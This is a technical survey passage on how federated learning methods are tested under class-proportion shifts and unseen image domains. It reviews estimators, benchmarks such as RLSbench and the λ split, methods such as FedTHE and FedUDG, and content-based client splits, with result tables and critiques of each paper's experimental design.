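Step 4 needs the class proportions of an unlabelled set. The classifier's errors can distort a count of its predictions, so Lipton and colleagues correct the count using error rates measured on labelled data. They call this method black box shift estimation. Epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966.

Suppose that a pneumonia detector flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. In a new month it flags 24% of all patients. If q is the true share of pneumonia, then

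0.24 = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q)

and q = 0.2. With k classes, the same reasoning gives k equations:

μ = C q

The vector μ holds the share of target images that the classifier assigns to each class. Entry (i, j) of the matrix C is the share of class j images that it assigns to class i, measured on held-out labelled source data. Multiplying μ by the inverse of C gives q, the estimated class proportions of the target images.

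The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, but three conditions must hold.

- P(x|y) must be the same in the source and the target, because otherwise the error rates in C do not apply to the target.
- Every class in the target must also occur in the source.
- C must be invertible. If a classifier treats wolves and huskies identically, many mixtures of the two produce the same predictions, and no calculation can separate them.

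Lipton and colleagues also bound the error. The bound falls as either the labelled or the unlabelled set grows, and rises steeply when C is close to non-invertible. Small samples can produce negative proportions, so Garg and colleagues mostly use RLLS, a regularised variant that allows only positive weights and pulls the estimate towards no change.

A combined shift breaks the first condition. Suppose the clinic buys a new scanner and the detector now flags only 60% of patients with pneumonia, while the false alarm rate stays at 10%. If 20% of patients have pneumonia, it flags 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 20% of everyone, and the estimate based on the old error rates is 14%. If instead the detection rate stays at 80% and the false alarm rate rises to 20%, the estimate is 31%. In both cases, a change in the images distorts the estimated class mix. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their setting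 violates the condition and use the estimators anyway. On image sets, an adapted classifier gave better estimates than a source-only one, presumably because its error rates on the target were closer to those on the source. They report that a gap remained between their results and those obtained with the true proportions.

RLSbench is a centralised benchmark, in which one party holds all the labelled source data and a large unlabelled sample of the target, and trains one model for that target. It has no clients, label skew between clients or weight averaging, so it cannot measure how well a federated method would perform. In a federated system the unlabelled images are also spread across clients, and a client with 50 new X-rays would have to estimate its class mix from those 50.

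### Personalised models under a new class mix

Changing the test set's class proportions matters even more when each client adapts the shared model to its own data, because the adapted model also learns that client's class proportions. *Test-Time Robust Personalization for Federated Learning* (Jiang and Lin, 2022) introduces a benchmark for this case and a method called FedTHE.

They divided CIFAR-10 among 20 clients with a Dirichlet split and set aside part of each client's images for testing. They then evaluated each client on five test sets.

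- **Own images:** the held-out images, with the same class mix as the client's training data.
- **Corrupted images:** the same images, each with one of 15 distortions, such as noise, blur or fog, at the highest of five severity levels.
- **CIFAR-10.1:** images from a later collection of 2,000 pictures in the same ten classes, divided so that each client kept its class mix.
- **Other clients' images:** an equally large sample from the other clients' test images, which changes the class mix but not the style.
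- **Mixture:** images from the four other sets in random order.

FedTHE gives each client a shared feature extractor and two classifiers, a global one trained by all clients and a personal one trained only on local data. For each test image, it chooses a weight e between 0 and 1 and adds e times the global scores to 1 − e times the personal scores. It chooses e without labels, using two criteria. One favours confident predictions. The other favours the global classifier if the image's features, smoothed with a running average over earlier test images, are close to the average over all clients, and the personal classifier if they are close to the client's own average. FedTHE+ also fine-tunes the whole network on each test image.

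The table gives accuracies in per cent for a small convolutional network at β = 0.1.

| Method | Own images | Corrupted | CIFAR-10.1 | Other clients' images | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, one shared model | 64.25 | 52.09 | 50.09 | 64.31 | 57.68 |
| FedAvg, fine-tuned by each client | 87.82 | 80.85 | 80.95 | 32.59 | 70.55 |
| FedTHE | 89.58 | 81.62 | 80.88 | 57.12 | 72.07 |
| FedTHE+ | 90.55 | 82.71 | 81.91 | 58.29 | 72.90 |

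Fine-tuning makes FedAvg 24 points better on a client's own images and 32 points worse on other clients' images. The fine-tuned model loses about 7 points when image quality changes and 55 when the class mix changes, so a test that kept the class mix fixed would not have revealed the largest weakness of personalisation. FedTHE recovers most of the loss but still does worse than the plain shared model on other clients' images.

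Each image in the mixture has at most one kind of shift, although the mixture looks the closest of these five test sets to a combined shift. On the mixture, a method that treats every image separately scores the average of its accuracies on the other four test sets. The fine-tuned model's four accuracies average 70.55%, exactly its score on the mixture. FedTHE's four accuracies average 77.3%, but its mixture score is 5 points lower. The likely cause is its running average over earlier images, which helps when one kind of shift persists and hurts when the kinds alternate. Without the running average, the gap is only about a point.

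An appendix does apply both shifts to the same image, by corrupting the other clients' images. With the small network, the fine-tuned model reached 26.84% and 46.43% accuracy at two levels of label skew, while FedTHE+ reached 44.78% and 53.34%. FedTHE+ clearly improved on the fine-tuned model, but the comparison omits plain FedAvg, which had scored 52.09% on corrupted images at β = 0.1 and 56.99% at β = 1. FedAvg's accuracy barely depends on whose images it classifies, so it would probably have beaten FedTHE+ here too.

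The size of the label shift in this benchmark depends on the training split. At β = 10, clients are nearly alike and hardly any label shift is left, so the fine-tuned model scores 74.55% on its own client's images and 71.98% on other clients' images. The benchmark also has no client whose test set consists mostly of one class that is rare everywhere, a case that the rule of Garg and colleagues can produce.

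### Changing the images and keeping the mix

*Is Heterogeneity Notorious?* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that Jiang and Lin combined changes in labels and images, and instead studies changes in the images separately to understand them better. Its method, FedICON, uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to images that belong together and different features to the rest. In training, images of the same class belong together. At test time there are no labels, so the client continues to tune the network by treating two distorted copies of the same image as a pair.

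In one experiment, 20 clients trained on CIFAR-10 and were tested on CIFAR-10.1, with each client keeping the same class proportions in both. At β = 0.1, FedICON's accuracy fell from 90.24% on the original test images to 86.47% on CIFAR-10.1. At β = 1, it fell from 79.43% to 72.41%. The FedICON paper emphasizes that the drop is smaller than for the other federated methods.

The comparison is less solid than it appears in the table, because most of FedICON's lead is over methods whose results come from another paper. The figures for FedAvg and several other methods, including their error margins, are identical to those of Jiang and Lin. The row for FedTHE contains the FedTHE+ figures at β = 0.1 but those of the weaker FedTHE at β = 1, where FedTHE+ had scored 82.05% and 68.45%. For T3A, which replaces the classifier with class averages that it updates from test images, Jiang and Lin report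 83.78% on the original images at β = 0.1, while Tan and colleagues report 90.79%. In Tan and colleagues' results, T3A also reached 85.91% on CIFAR-10.1, half a point behind FedICON and well within the error margins.

Every client keeps its class mix, so this experiment does not test how FedICON handles label shift, and there is reason to doubt that it handles it well. *FLUX* (2025), a paper on grouping similar clients, warns that contrastive losses can collapse on small or imbalanced test batches, and that making predictions more confident can reinforce errors. FedICON did not collapse on the imbalanced test sets that Tan and colleagues used at β = 0.1, but their imbalance matched that of the training data.

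### Both shifts on the same images

Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025) combine label shift and domain shift in *pFedBBN*. They start from a classifier trained on clean images and give ten clients unlabelled CIFAR images with the most severe distortions. They make the clients' class mixes uneven with a Dirichlet split, using β values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.005. At the lowest value, most clients see only a few classes.

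Iftee and colleagues change batch normalisation, a layer that rescales features by their mean and variance over a batch of images. Many adaptation methods recompute these statistics on the test images. If 180 of the 200 images in a batch are cats, the new mean is mostly the mean of cats, and this shifts the features of all other classes. Iftee and colleagues instead use predicted labels to keep a separate mean and variance for each class, then average them with equal weight. Clients then exchange models, giving more weight to clients with similar statistics.

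On distorted CIFAR-10 images, the classifier without any adaptation scored between 56% and 59%, whether the class mixes were equal or uneven. With equal mixes, TENT, which adjusts the normalisation layers until predictions become more confident, reached 81.08%. The unadapted classifier's scores are to be expected, because the clients' images together still cover all classes. They imply that in this test a change in class mix does harm mainly through its effect on adaptation. The paper reports that its method beats the other federated and test-time methods.

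*Fed-ADE* covers clients whose data changes gradually over time. The server measures the matrix C on its pretraining data and sends it to the clients. Each client combines C with its own predictions to estimate its current class mix, using the estimator of Lipton and colleagues. The client then trains to reduce its expected error, which is the sum of the class errors on the original data, weighted by the estimated mix. It takes larger training steps when its predictions and features change more between batches.

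The experiments test label shift and image change separately. But when the images change, C and the class errors from the original data no longer apply to the client's data, for the same reason as with the new scanner. Cases where class proportions and image quality change together would test this weakness, and a hospital is likely to see them in winter.

### Are resampled class mixes realistic?

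A Dirichlet draw is arguably as artificial in the test set as in the training split. The class shares are unrelated except that they must sum to 1, while real diseases rise and fall together. Few users would encounter a test set in which two random images belong to the same class 70% of the time. Real changes in the class mix also often come with changes in the images, as in the COVID-19 example, whereas the draw is independent of the images.

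These points are correct, and they rule out reading any single figure from such a test as a forecast. The test has a narrower purpose, which is to show when adaptation methods fail. Many of them implicitly assume that class proportions stay the same, and the test breaks this assumption to varying degrees. The order of the results, from no effect at a = 10 to worse than the baseline at a = 0.5, is informative even if no clinic has exactly these proportions. Garg and colleagues themselves advise practitioners to treat performance on any benchmark with caution.

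Resampling the test set is most useful for evaluating methods that learn from the test images. A fixed classifier makes the same prediction for each image whatever the class proportions, so its accuracy under any proportions can be calculated from its recall on each class, and resampling adds little. A method such as TENT adapts to the test images, so its recalls depend on the class proportions and can only be measured by running it on a resampled test set.

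Severe draws also leave few images. If a balanced test set has 1,000 images in each of ten classes, a mix in which one class makes up 80% can contain at most 1,250 images without repeats. In a small set such as Office-Home, a comparable mix would leave perhaps a dozen. This is one reason to average over many pairs, as Garg and colleagues do. Experimenters who know the target population can avoid part of the problem by replacing the Dirichlet draw with proportions from records such as a hospital's monthly case counts.

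## Testing on a domain no client has trained on

Most of the adaptation methods in RLSbench train on unlabelled images from the target domain before being tested on it. A hospital that joins a federation next year cannot supply such images today. Some researchers therefore accept a test as evidence of generalisation only if the experimenter withholds a whole domain, images and labels, from every client and runs the finished model on it. *ATR-Bench* (Ashraf, Peerzada et al., 2025) calls the setting with unlabelled target images federated domain adaptation and the setting with a withheld domain federated domain generalisation. It criticises most federated learning research for concentrating on accuracy on the kinds of data that clients already have.

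Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization*, give the main argument for testing on a domain no client has trained on. Differences among clients are independent of differences between training and test data, so a method that handles the first may fail on the second. For example, a model that several hospitals train together should also work at a new hospital that joins the network.

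The argument is sound, but a held-out domain is probably a harsher test than a new hospital with a familiar scanner. *Federated Domain Generalization with Latent Space Inversion* (Palakkadavath, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses "client" and "domain" interchangeably because each of its clients has its own domain.

### Leave-one-domain-out

Image sets with a handful of domains usually get a rotation, which researchers call leave-one-domain-out testing.

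1. Pick one domain as the target and remove all its images.
2. Distribute the other domains among the clients and train the shared model.
3. Measure the model's accuracy on the target.
4. Start again with the next domain as the target, until each has had its turn.
5. Average the accuracies.

PACS has four domains, so one method needs four training runs, one per held-out domain, or twelve with three random seeds. The average across these domains measures how well a method does on a typical unseen domain. Bai and colleagues also set a stricter goal of minimising the loss on the worst test domain.

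Average accuracy across unseen domains can differ considerably from accuracy on one of them. *FedUDG* (Ren, Gan and Yu, 2026) trained FedAvg on three PACS domains at a time and tested it on the fourth. Accuracy was 92.56% on photographs, 77.08% on art paintings, 77.87% on cartoons and 81.11% on sketches. The average is 82.15%, but a new client whose images were art paintings would get about 77%.

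Holding out each camera in turn is impractical for iWildCam, which has 323 cameras, so experimenters use one fixed split, with 243 cameras for training, 32 for choosing the model and 48 for testing.

### The λ split

Bai and colleagues object that earlier tests of federated domain generalisation used few domains and always had the same number of clients as domains. Their benchmark covers 14 methods on five image sets and two text sets, mostly with 100 clients. They needed a new rule to split any number of domains among any number of clients. They required the rule to separate the domains as far as possible at its strongest setting. It also had to give every image to exactly one client and leave no client empty.

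They reject the Dirichlet split because it fails the second condition. This objection applies to the design of Hsu and colleagues, which gives each client a fixed number of images, and to Office-Home-LDS, which leaves most training images unused. But the class-by-class version of Yurochkin and colleagues assigns every image, although a client can end up with none.

Under the new rule, the experimenter first assigns each domain to one or more clients, its owners. If there are more domains than clients, the experimenter takes the domains from largest to smallest and gives each to the client with the fewest images so far. If there are more clients than domains, each domain first gets one owner, and each remaining client then joins the domain with the most images per owner. This keeps the clients similar in size, because a client with 99% of the images would make the training nearly centralised.

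The second step mixes the domains. Client c receives this many images of domain d:

n(d,c) = λ · n_d / C + (1 − λ) · o(d,c) · n_d / K_d

Here n_d is the number of images in domain d, C is the number of clients and K_d is the number of owners. The factor o(d,c) is 1 if client c owns the domain and 0 otherwise. The first term spreads a fraction λ of the domain evenly over all clients, and the second divides the rest among the owners.

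Suppose a domain has 1,000 images and one owner among four clients. At λ = 0.1, each client gets 0.1 × 250 = 25 images from the first term. The owner gets another 900 from the second term, for a total of 925.

| λ | Images at the owner | Images at each of the other three clients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 625 | 125 |
| 0.1 | 925 | 25 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The clients together hold the same images at every λ, so a change in accuracy between two values of λ comes from how the images are distributed among them. In Office-Home-LDS, a change in accuracy between two values of β can come from a change in the pool of images.

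But λ does not set the class proportions. Each client inherits the class mix of its domains, and that mix varies between domains, so lowering λ adds some label skew along with the domain skew. The amount depends on the dataset, and it could be large in iWildCam, where the animals differ from camera to camera.

### Two measures of difficulty

Bai and colleagues define two ratios to describe how hard an image set is. Both are based on ordinary training, which minimises average error, with no special method for new domains.

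R_DG measures how hard the unseen domain is. The experimenter trains one model on the training domains and a second on the same images plus 80% of the test domain, then scores both on the remaining 20%. R_DG is the first score divided by the second. It is 0.960 for PACS, so a model not trained on the test style scores nearly as high as one that was. For iWildCam it is 0.449, so the first model scores less than half as high as the second on the test cameras.

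The extra images expose the second model to both the appearance of the test domain and the animals common there, and they enlarge its training set. A low R_DG is therefore evidence of a hard combined shift, but it does not distinguish label shift from domain shift.

R_FL(λ) measures the difficulty of federated training. It is FedAvg's score divided by the score of a central model trained on the pooled images, with both models tested on new images from the training domains. R_FL(λ) is 1.000 at every λ on PACS, but on iWildCam it falls from 0.869 at λ = 1 to 0.714 at λ = 0.1 and 0.571 at λ = 0.

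The iWildCam values equal, to three decimal places, the ratios of the same two models' scores on the unseen cameras. Bai and colleagues therefore probably calculated them on the test domains, although their definition excludes those domains. If so, the values do not separate the effect of federated training from the effect of the unfamiliar cameras.

### FedAvg is hard to beat

The next table gives scores on unseen domains for the four image sets in which the benchmark holds out whole domains. The scores are accuracies, except for iWildCam, where they are macro F1. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each class and then averages over the classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

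| Image set | What a domain is | R_DG | Central model | FedAvg, λ = 1 | FedAvg, λ = 0.1 | FedAvg, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | A writer | 1.000 | 0.854 | 0.837 | 0.838 | 0.834 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | A hospital | 0.969 | 0.903 | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.948 |
| PACS | A style | 0.960 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.955 | 0.954 |
| iWildCam | A camera | 0.449 | 0.343 | 0.298 | 0.245 | 0.196 |

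Separating the domains did not measurably lower scores on the first three sets, but it lowered FedAvg's score on iWildCam by a third. Bai and colleagues recommend iWildCam for most future evaluations, and the table supports that recommendation. An experimenter who used only PACS would conclude that it doesn't matter how domains are spread over clients.

The PACS result also covers only one test domain, because Bai and colleagues did not rotate the domains. They trained the clients on cartoons and sketches and used art paintings to choose the model. The appendix lists the test domain as "Painting", but the only domain left is photographs. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, FedAvg scored more than 11 points higher on photographs than on any other held-out PACS domain. Bai and colleagues note that R_DG might differ with another test domain.

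The other 13 methods mostly did worse than FedAvg. The table shows a selection, with a dash where a method does not apply.

| Method | What it adds to FedAvg | PACS, λ = 1 / 0.1 / 0 | iWildCam, λ = 1 / 0.1 / 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | – | 0.948 / 0.955 / 0.954 | 0.298 / 0.245 / 0.196 |
| GroupDRO | Gives more weight to the domain with the largest error | 0.944 / 0.945 / – | 0.134 / 0.198 / – |
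| IRM | Seeks features for which one classifier suits every domain | 0.920 / 0.856 / – | 0.196 / 0.179 / – |
| Fish | Aligns the training signals of different domains | 0.653 / 0.345 / – | 0.183 / 0.154 / – |
| SCAFFOLD | Corrects client drift | 0.896 / 0.892 / 0.896 | 0.281 / 0.255 / 0.178 |
| FedDG | Shares part of the images' frequency information | 0.933 / 0.947 / 0.943 | 0.274 / 0.235 / 0.167 |
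| FedADG | Trains a feature generator and a discriminator at each client | 0.943 / 0.942 / 0.935 | 0.259 / 0.251 / 0.164 |
| FedSR | Penalises complex features | 0.640 / 0.548 / 0.537 | 0.177 / 0.141 / 0.086 |
| FedGMA | Favours changes on which the clients agree | 0.750 / 0.730 / 0.724 | 0.223 / 0.151 / 0.091 |

FedAvg scored highest among the federated methods in five of these six settings. In the sixth, iWildCam at λ = 0.1, SCAFFOLD and FedADG were slightly ahead. No federated method matched the central model on iWildCam.

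GroupDRO, IRM and Fish come from centralised research and work by comparing domains, so they reduce to plain training at λ = 0, where each client has only one domain. At λ = 0.1, clients still have few examples from a second domain. The roughly 5,000 PACS training images give each of 100 clients about 50, and by the formula a client that owns cartoons has about 47 cartoons and three sketches. This is probably why IRM loses six points between λ = 1 and λ = 0.1. Fish had the best centralised score on iWildCam, 0.354, but fell to 0.183 among clients with fully mixed data, so small clients seem to hurt such methods even without domain skew.

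The dashes for iWildCam are also inconsistent with the 100 clients given in the results table. With 243 cameras, each of those clients would own two or three even at λ = 0, and these methods would apply. The table of running times and one of the plots instead give 243 clients. Each client would then own one camera, which fits the dashes.

Bai and colleagues also varied the number of clients from 1 to 200, training for 50 rounds on PACS. The accuracy of FedAvg and FedDG hardly changed, while the adapted centralised methods lost a lot of accuracy from about ten clients. Bai and colleagues report that FedADG and FedSR failed with more than 20 clients. FedSR's low scores in the table agree with this, but FedADG scored about 0.94 with 100 clients in the main PACS runs, perhaps because those lasted 80 rounds.

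A further experiment kept the amount of computation fixed and reduced the number of rounds, so that each client trained for longer between averages. Longer local training normally increases client drift, but the accuracy of most methods on the unseen PACS domain first rose and then fell. Similarly, FedAvg scored about 4.5 points above the central model on Camelyon17. More drift therefore does not necessarily make a model worse on unseen domains.

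Specialised methods did clearly better than FedAvg on one image set, CelebA, where the model predicts hair colour from portraits. This test evaluates subgroups that are present in the training data, not a held-out domain. At λ = 0, FedAvg scored 0.446 and AFL, which gives more weight to domains with large errors, scored 0.828. Reweighting known groups seems much easier than preparing for unknown ones.

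### Label skew inside each training domain

Ren and colleagues add controlled label skew to leave-one-domain-out testing. Their method, FedUDG, is for federations in which only some clients have labels. The server keeps a slowly changing average of past models, called the teacher, which predicts labels for the unlabelled images. A predicted label is used only if two classifiers agree on the class with at least 80% confidence. One of these classifiers learns only from true labels, which should stop errors from reinforcing themselves.

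The test uses a part of DomainNet with seven classes and six domains, and VLCS, which has five classes in four collections of photographs. Each domain is the target once. A Dirichlet split divides each class of each remaining domain among three clients, only one of which has labels. The table gives the average accuracy over all targets, in per cent.

| Image set | β | FedUDG | Best other method |
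|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, 7 classes | 10 | 79.08 | 78.83 (FedIIR) |
| DomainNet, 7 classes | 1 | 77.92 | 77.58 (FedIIR) |
| DomainNet, 7 classes | 0.1 | 70.95 | 70.06 (FedDIM) |
| VLCS | 10 | 74.40 | 74.29 (FedIIR) |
| VLCS | 1 | 73.06 | 73.26 (FedIIR) |
| VLCS | 0.1 | 62.85 | 61.36 (RSCFed) |

FedUDG loses little more than a point of accuracy when β falls from 10 to 1, but much more when β falls further to 0.1. The total loss is 8.13 points on DomainNet and 11.55 on VLCS. Here, β affects accuracy far more than the choice between the leading methods does. These losses are averages over targets, and individual targets differ widely. On VLCS, FedUDG's accuracy drops from 68.06% to 39.86% on VOC2007, but only from 97.17% to 95.22% on Caltech101.

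Client drift can't be blamed for the whole loss, because β also changes what the labelled data contains. At β = 10, the labelled client usually has between a sixth and a half of its domain's images of a class. At β = 0.1, if the shares are plain Dirichlet draws, it has less than 1% of them in 43% of cases. Other clients have the rest, but without labels. VLCS has only three labelled clients, and in about one draw in three, at least one of its five classes would have almost no labelled images on any client. On the DomainNet subset, which has five labelled clients, this would happen in about one draw in ten. This difference is consistent with the larger loss on VLCS. As in Office-Home-LDS, a low β can also leave a class with labels in only one or two styles.

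In a separate test, each PACS domain is the target in turn, the other three provide the labelled clients, and all six DomainNet domains provide unlabelled ones. FedUDG's lead over the best other method is larger here, at 2.39 to 3.51 points. But DomainNet also contains sketches, photographs and paintings, which stay in training when the matching PACS domain is the target. The model has therefore trained on the style of those three targets, though not on their images, so they are not strictly held-out domains. With one client per domain, the unlabelled clients added 3.3 to 4.9 points on photographs, art paintings and sketches but only 2.2 on cartoons, the one PACS style without a direct counterpart in DomainNet.

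The PACS test also gives some support to the idea that only unseen domains test generalisation. Four semi-supervised methods used the unlabelled clients but aimed at accuracy on participating clients. All four did worse on the unseen target than four domain generalisation methods that ignored the unlabelled clients and so trained on less data from fewer domains.

Ren and colleagues leave FedAvg out of their main comparison and report it only in a study of FedUDG's components. It scored 82.15%, higher than all four semi-supervised methods and FedAlign, one of the four domain generalisation methods. FedDIM, the best of the other three domain generalisation methods, scored two points higher than FedAvg. There is no FedAvg result for the tests with a Dirichlet split, although Bai and colleagues recommend always including FedAvg.

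### Long-tailed classes

A class distribution is long-tailed when a few classes have most of the images and many classes have few. *FedTAIL* (Gupta, Jangid and colleagues, 2025) addresses long-tailed distributions together with unseen domains. It uses leave-one-domain-out testing on PACS, Office-Home, Digits-DG (a set of digit collections) and a 126-class subset of DomainNet, with one client per domain.

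The FedTAIL experiments add no class imbalance to the image sets. The tail consists of whatever differences in class size the sets already have, so there is no equivalent of β to vary and no way to find the point at which the method breaks down. Digits-DG has no tail, since by the paper's own figures every digit makes up 10% of every domain. FedTAIL's lead over the best other method is nevertheless largest there, at 7.4 points, compared with 3.6 on the DomainNet subset, 0.8 on Office-Home and 0.4 on PACS. Most of the gain on digits must therefore come from something other than better treatment of rare classes.

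Part of the method is meant to help rare classes. For each class, it looks for a small change in the model's weights that raises the error on that class most, and trains the model to withstand this change. It then weights the loss of each class c by

γ_c = 1 / (1 + σ_c)

where σ_c measures how sharply the loss curves. Gupta and colleagues explain that rare, poorly trained classes have sharply curved losses and receive more weight. The formula does the reverse. A class with σ_c = 0.25 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with σ_c = 4 gets 0.2. On PACS, this part of the method raised the average from 88.2% to 89.6%, but the explanation for the gain cannot be right if the code follows the formula.

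The comparison has other weaknesses as a federated test. The rival methods are centralised, so the results do not show how FedTAIL compares with other federated methods. FedTAIL also trains a discriminator to tell domains apart, but a client with one domain has nothing to tell apart. The same problem explains the dashes in the benchmark of Bai and colleagues. Finally, the method uses class frequencies for each domain, and the appendix lists them for all four PACS domains. Gupta and colleagues do not state whether they exclude the target's frequencies. If the target's frequencies are included, the model has some information about the labels of the test domain.

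### The class mix of the held-out domain

All three papers either vary the class proportions among the training clients or inherit them, but none sets the proportions of the held-out domain. Bai et al. and Gupta et al. use the target domain's own class mix, and Ren et al. describe no resampling of it. The label shift between training and test therefore depends on the image set rather than on a deliberate choice, and it changes each time a different domain is held out.

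An experimenter could control the target's class mix by resampling the target, as Garg and colleagues do, and set the label skew among clients with a Dirichlet split inside the training domains. β, the choice of target and the target's class mix would then vary independently. The number of images again limits this design. PACS has 3,929 sketches, but only about 80 of them (2%) show houses, compared with 17% of the photographs. A test set of sketches with the class mix of the photographs could therefore have at most about 480 images without repeats. DomainNet and iWildCam have more images, but many of their classes are small within a single domain, so an experimenter would have to restrict the test to the common classes.

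## Client differences taken from image content or real institutions

The tests described so far take image styles from ready-made domains, and class proportions from a random draw or from the image set itself. Siomos and colleagues object to the random draw because it leaves out differences in how the images of each class look. Researchers who share this view base client differences on image content or on records of where real images were made.

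### Splitting by image content

Siomos and colleagues describe any split by a representation function Φ, which turns each image into a description, and an assignment rule π, which uses the descriptions to assign each image to exactly one client. The Dirichlet label split is a special case in which Φ returns only the class label. Other choices of Φ need no labels, so they also suit tasks in which an image has no single class, such as finding all the objects in a street scene.

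Their first new split, the clustered split, works as follows.

1. DINOv2, a network pretrained on unlabelled images, turns each image into an embedding.
2. A compression step shortens the embeddings while keeping similar images close together.
3. The k-means algorithm places as many centres among the embeddings as there are clients. It assigns each image to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats this until little changes.
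4. Each client receives one cluster.

This split has no equivalent of β, so its severity changes only with the number of clients. More clients mean narrower clusters. *FedMPT* (2026), a method for images that show several objects, uses a similar split and gives each client one cluster of embeddings.

The second new split uses properties that people can name. For Food101, a set of food photographs, the properties are cuisine, preparation, composition, texture and formality. A vision-language model describes each image with respect to one property, and a language model sorts the descriptions into a few categories, such as "crispy" or "soft". Each client m then draws its preferences p over the categories of every property c from a Dirichlet distribution. An image with categories ℓ_c goes to client m with a probability proportional to the product of that client's preferences:

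π_m ∝ Π_c p_{m,c}(ℓ_c)

Suppose client A gives Italian food a preference of 0.6 and crispy food 0.5, while client B gives them 0.2 and 0.1. The products for a crispy Italian dish are 0.30 and 0.02, so client A gets it with probability 0.94. If only cuisine were used, the probability would be 0.75.

The automatic labels are usable but imperfect. On Food101, the cuisine labels match human labels for 73% of the images. The concentration β is a property of the preferences here, so β = 0.1 gives a different degree of unevenness in this split than in a label split.

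### Measuring how much clients differ

Siomos and colleagues measure the difference between every pair of clients and average the results. For class proportions they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the class proportions of two clients and M = (P + Q)/2 is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y P(y) ln(P(y)/M(y)) + ½ Σ_y Q(y) ln(Q(y)/M(y))

The divergence is 0 when two clients have identical class proportions. With natural logarithms, its maximum is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, reached when the clients share no classes. If one client has 90% cats and 10% dogs and the other has the reverse, the divergence is 0.37. The paper does not state the base of its logarithm, but the expected value for a Dirichlet split at β = 0.1 is 0.558 with natural logarithms, close to the 0.559 to 0.587 that Siomos and colleagues measured.

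Two measures cover the features of the images. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares how similar images are within a client and between clients:

MMD² = E[s(x, x′)] + E[s(z, z′)] − 2 E[s(x, z)]

Here x and x′ are random images from one client, z and z′ are random images from the other, and E is an average. The similarity s is close to 1 for images with nearly the same features and close to 0 for images with very different features. If the two clients' images come from the same distribution, the three terms cancel.

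The Fréchet Inception distance, or FID, compares only the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of the features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID also depends on sample size. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, randomly split clients differ only by chance, yet their FID is 3.3 with five clients and 13.2 with 20. So FID values for different numbers of clients are not directly comparable.

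Siomos and colleagues compute the features for both measures with InceptionV3, a different network from the one used to form the clusters. If they used the same network for both steps, the split would score high simply because it separates images by the same features that the measures compare.

### What the splits do to training

The table shows results for Tiny-ImageNet with ten clients. MMD is in hundredths. The last column gives FedAvg's accuracy after 100 rounds, in per cent.

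| Split | Label divergence (JSD) | MMD | FID | FedAvg accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.005 | 0.00 | 6.6 | 74.63 |
| Dirichlet label split, β = 0.1 | 0.572 | 0.55 | 39.0 | 71.56 |
| Described properties, β = 1 | 0.168 | 0.93 | 30.9 | 71.32 |
| Described properties, β = 0.1 | 0.240 | 1.33 | 42.1 | 70.43 |
| Clustered | 0.655 | 9.70 | 146 | 64.84 |

The clustered split uses no labels, yet its label divergence is close to the maximum and higher than the Dirichlet split's. Its MMD is about 18 times that of the Dirichlet split. Compared with random splitting, the clustered split lowers FedAvg's accuracy by almost 10 points, and the Dirichlet split lowers it by about 3.

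The split by described properties gives the best argument that label proportions alone don't determine how much accuracy falls. At β = 0.1, it has less than half the label divergence of the Dirichlet split but lowers accuracy slightly more. This result is fragile because the Dirichlet split lowers accuracy more with five or 20 clients, and each accuracy comes from a single run.

A separate experiment compared seven federated algorithms on Tiny-ImageNet under different training settings, with three runs each. The table shows results for four of the algorithms, starting from pretrained weights. FedSAM trains toward weights where small changes raise the loss only slightly, and FedNova corrects for clients that take different numbers of training steps.

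| Algorithm | Dirichlet label split, β = 0.1 | Described properties, β = 0.1 | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 54.73 | 55.97 | 42.11 |
| SCAFFOLD | 55.63 | 58.37 | 40.89 |
| FedSAM | 55.45 | 57.27 | 45.66 |
| FedNova | 54.22 | 55.72 | 26.32 |

SCAFFOLD and FedSAM are practically tied under label skew, but FedSAM leads by almost 5 points under the clustered split. When training starts from random weights, FedSAM is the worst of the seven algorithms under label skew and the best under the clustered split. An experimenter who tested only with a Dirichlet split could choose the wrong algorithm for clients that differ in other ways. Siomos and colleagues also report rank correlations between the two orderings of −0.571 from random weights and 0.179 from pretrained ones. These correlations are weaker evidence, because they rest on only seven algorithms, several of which are within a few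 tenths of a point of each other under label skew.

### The clusters mix label skew and feature skew

MMD and FID compare the clients' P(x), which also changes when only the class proportions change. The clustered split's high MMD could therefore come from class proportions rather than from how images look. If one client holds the vehicle classes and another the animal classes, their features differ greatly, even if each class looks the same everywhere. In the clustered split of Tiny-ImageNet, one client has vehicles at about 10.6 times the usual rate, and another has food at 9.8 times. A Dirichlet split gives each client a random assortment of classes, so most differences in features average out.

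Measuring feature skew separately would require comparing images of the same class at different clients, but clients share few classes when the label divergence is 0.655 out of a possible 0.693.

Siomos and colleagues also applied the clustered split to three datasets that have natural clients, keeping the number of clients the same. FEMNIST has 3,550 clients, one per writer, and Fed-ISIC2019 contains skin images from six types of imaging equipment.

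| Image set | JSD, natural clients | JSD, clusters | MMD, natural clients | MMD, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-ISIC2019 | 0.115 | 0.028 | 2.7 | 19.2 |
| Office-Caltech | 0.010 | 0.684 | 1.6 | 33.4 |
| FEMNIST | 0.130 | 0.643 | 4.3 | 46.5 |

On Office-Caltech, which has four domains, k-means with four clusters must have grouped the images by kind of object rather than by domain, because the label divergence is almost at its maximum. On Fed-ISIC2019, the clusters have almost the same mix of diagnoses but very different features. The same method therefore produces mostly label skew on one dataset and mostly feature skew on another, and the experimenter does not control which.

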